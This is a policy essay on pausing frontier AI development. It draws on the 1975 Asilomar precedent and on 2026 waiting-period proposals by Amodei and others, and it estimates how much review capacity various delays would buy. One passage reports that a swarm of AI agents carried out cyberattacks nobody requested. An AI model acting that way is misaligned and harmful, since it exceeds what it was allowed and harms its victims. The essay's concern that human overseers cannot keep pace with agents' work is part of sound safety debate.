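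Berg and the others asked the US National Institutes of Health to set up a committee that would oversee research into the dangers, find ways to keep altered organisms from spreading, and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the following year.

About 150 people attended that meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should still wait. The precautions included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience made the dangers look smaller than scientists had feared.

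The scientists at Asilomar agreed on how to work safely even though they still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were. An AI company could similarly use a pause to decide which unreviewed outputs may enter a training run, who can approve an exception and what evidence that person needs. It could write these rules in weeks, even if nobody could yet judge the research itself.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the pause covered all of them, so a scientist who waited lost little ground to others. Bacteria are also easier to contain than a mistaken idea, which people can pass on in conversation. And the biologists had no backlog of finished experiments to read. Their pause shows that a short halt can produce useful rules, but not that it can help reviewers understand work already done.

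Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI also added security measures in connection with its two-week pause in the summer of 2026.

### The waiting periods of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays on slowing AI development in the autumn of 2026. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

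Amodei wants companies to use the extra time to align their models and build safeguards, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. More time would also allow for public debate. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant problems. He compares studying alignment then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and people used that time to advance alignment.

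The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30 and outlines a law for companies at the frontier. The law would include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the period substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

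Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The company can still use it for safety and security work, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This pause restricts use of the model that does the research rather than use of the research it produces.

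Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It plans to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The delay is a partial pause on production, since the company's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time.

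Anthropic's planned work includes fixing security vulnerabilities, setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning training data, and replacing outside software with its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause is to last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

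Both essays mention human understanding. Amodei fears that self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it, and he thinks letting AI build its own successors without human understanding would be dangerous. But he presents the waiting period as a way to slow that process. According to Slashdot, he also argues that even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a new model before it helps build the next. Studying a new model is different from understanding the research that agents have already produced.

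The value of such a wait depends on how its terms are defined. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to stop one that is already doing harm.

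Under annawang's proposal, the company could keep training the model during the wait. Stopping training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also let improved methods accumulate unused, so progress could jump when training resumed.

### What 14 or 90 days could buy

The table applies the two waiting periods to earlier examples. The staff has 200 hours a week and a deep review takes 20 hours. The individual reviewers work 40 hours a week on one important output with a serious flaw. As before, the numbers are invented.

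| | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reviews by the whole staff | 20 | 128 |
| Highest flaw rate consistent with a clean random sample (95% confidence, d = 0.3) | 46% | 8% |
| Chance that the time-limited reviewer finds the flaw | 82% | 95% |
| Chance that the comprehension-limited reviewer finds it | 15% | 15% |
| The same, after 500 hours of successful study | too little time | 57% |

Two weeks would help a competent reviewer check one key result, but would be far too short to clear a backlog, especially since agents can keep working with the previous model. At 100 outputs a week, the backlog would grow by 180 during a 14-day wait and by almost 1,160 during a 90-day wait.

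The sample in the second row would have to come from the new model, because reviews of an older model's work may not apply to it. The company could give the new model trial research during the wait, keep the results out of other work, and review a random selection. Even if reviewers found no flaws in a 14-day sample, almost half of the outputs could still be flawed. Ninety days would give a much more useful limit on the share of flawed outputs, but only if d really was 0.3.

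For reviewers who don't yet understand the output, only the last row offers hope, and it depends on their study succeeding. In the 90-day case, the reviewer would study for twelve and a half weeks and have about 14 hours left to read the output. That could be enough if the subject has a textbook or a good teacher. But after nearly three years, Project LANA was still unsure about the crucial step in Mochizuki's proof. More reading may not help at all in judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations that nobody can safely create.

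Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. annawang points out that more capable models may have problems that are harder to expose in a short period, such as those that arise when agents work in swarms, pursue long tasks or have lasting memories. A company can't observe an agent's behaviour over a month-long project in 14 days, however many reviewers it has.

### The case for waiting years

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, welcomed the waiting period but considers it much too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work.

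Lifland's median estimate was that the proposed law would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the 60- to 90-day wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, repeated for each model, would delay these two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

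These effects are small because companies would continue their research during the delay, using their best approved model, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Both sets of estimates come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the extra year that Amodei mentioned as the lower end of what would help.

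Häggström (2026) reached a similar view with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei answers that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

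In reply, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This plan responds to the charge that a pause must hand the lead to an authoritarian state, but it depends on officials judging China's intentions correctly and in time.

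The disagreement about how long a pause should last is partly about what work remains. Engineers know how to protect model weights and clean data, and six weeks can make a real difference to both tasks. If researchers still lack a sound way to judge whether a superhuman AI is aligned, weeks are too few, and no particular number of years is sure to be enough, because nobody can predict when they will find one.

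### Whether institutions are the real limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the assumption that alignment research is limited mainly by the capability of AI. Some AI companies expect to solve alignment by automating the research. The most ambitious version of this plan relies on that assumption, which implies that alignment research will speed up as more capable and dangerous systems arrive. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

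According to the paper, the main obstacles are structural, and useful progress depends on building the capacity of institutions. That is an objection to relying on a burst of automated research, but also to a pause that provides only time. If a company stops its agents for three months but keeps the same reviewers, procedures and incentives, the obstacles remain.

People can use the pause to build that capacity, and Anthropic's transfer of staff is a step in this direction. Constantin reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens in recent months. One hundred people working 40 hours a week for six weeks have 24,000 hours. If they did only deep reviews, at 20 hours each, they could complete 1,200, which is more than the backlog in the example.

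They won't spend their time that way, and most would first have to learn the subject. But the figure shows that moving people can matter much more than the length of a pause. One reason to delay a model as well is that the next training run then doesn't need the senior researchers who move.

### What a pause costs

Delaying useful AI delays its benefits. Amodei takes this delay personally because his father died of a disease that researchers found a cure for a few years later. If AI is going to speed up medicine, some people will die during a long pause who would otherwise have lived. A pause limited to unreviewed research or to the newest model does much less of this harm than a general halt, since doctors and scientists can keep using the models they already have.

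A pause could do far more harm if it proved difficult to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that restarting may be hard once investors lose confidence. wolajacy therefore thinks a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

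That is a serious objection to stopping the whole industry for years, but a weak one to a delay of weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its measures, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can't show how investors would react to a long halt, and other news may have affected the price. But the rise does show that a company can announce a costly delay without driving investors away.

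A more immediate drawback is losing ground to rivals. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a careful company falls behind, more of the most advanced research may happen at companies that check less.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can set conditions on its pause. It would stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others didn't follow. The company would then fall behind by only a limited amount, and might persuade its rivals to stop too. Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, also cautions that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

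Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, wants rules that apply to all the leading companies. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of case-by-case decisions. He also said companies had to use the time to set up preventative controls, and that these still seemed to be missing.

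Finally, agents may produce more after a pause than before it. Suppose researchers spend a four-week halt writing instructions for new tasks, and the agents then produce 200 outputs a week instead of 100. Four weeks after the restart, they will have produced 800, as many as in eight weeks without a pause. The company can prevent this by limiting the agents' running time after the restart to the share that its reviewers can support (μ/λ).

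Anthropic's six-week delay could have the same problem, because the company's smaller experiments continue and it can use their results in the January training run. The 14-day wait is less vulnerable, because the company would have to repeat it for every model that advances the frontier.
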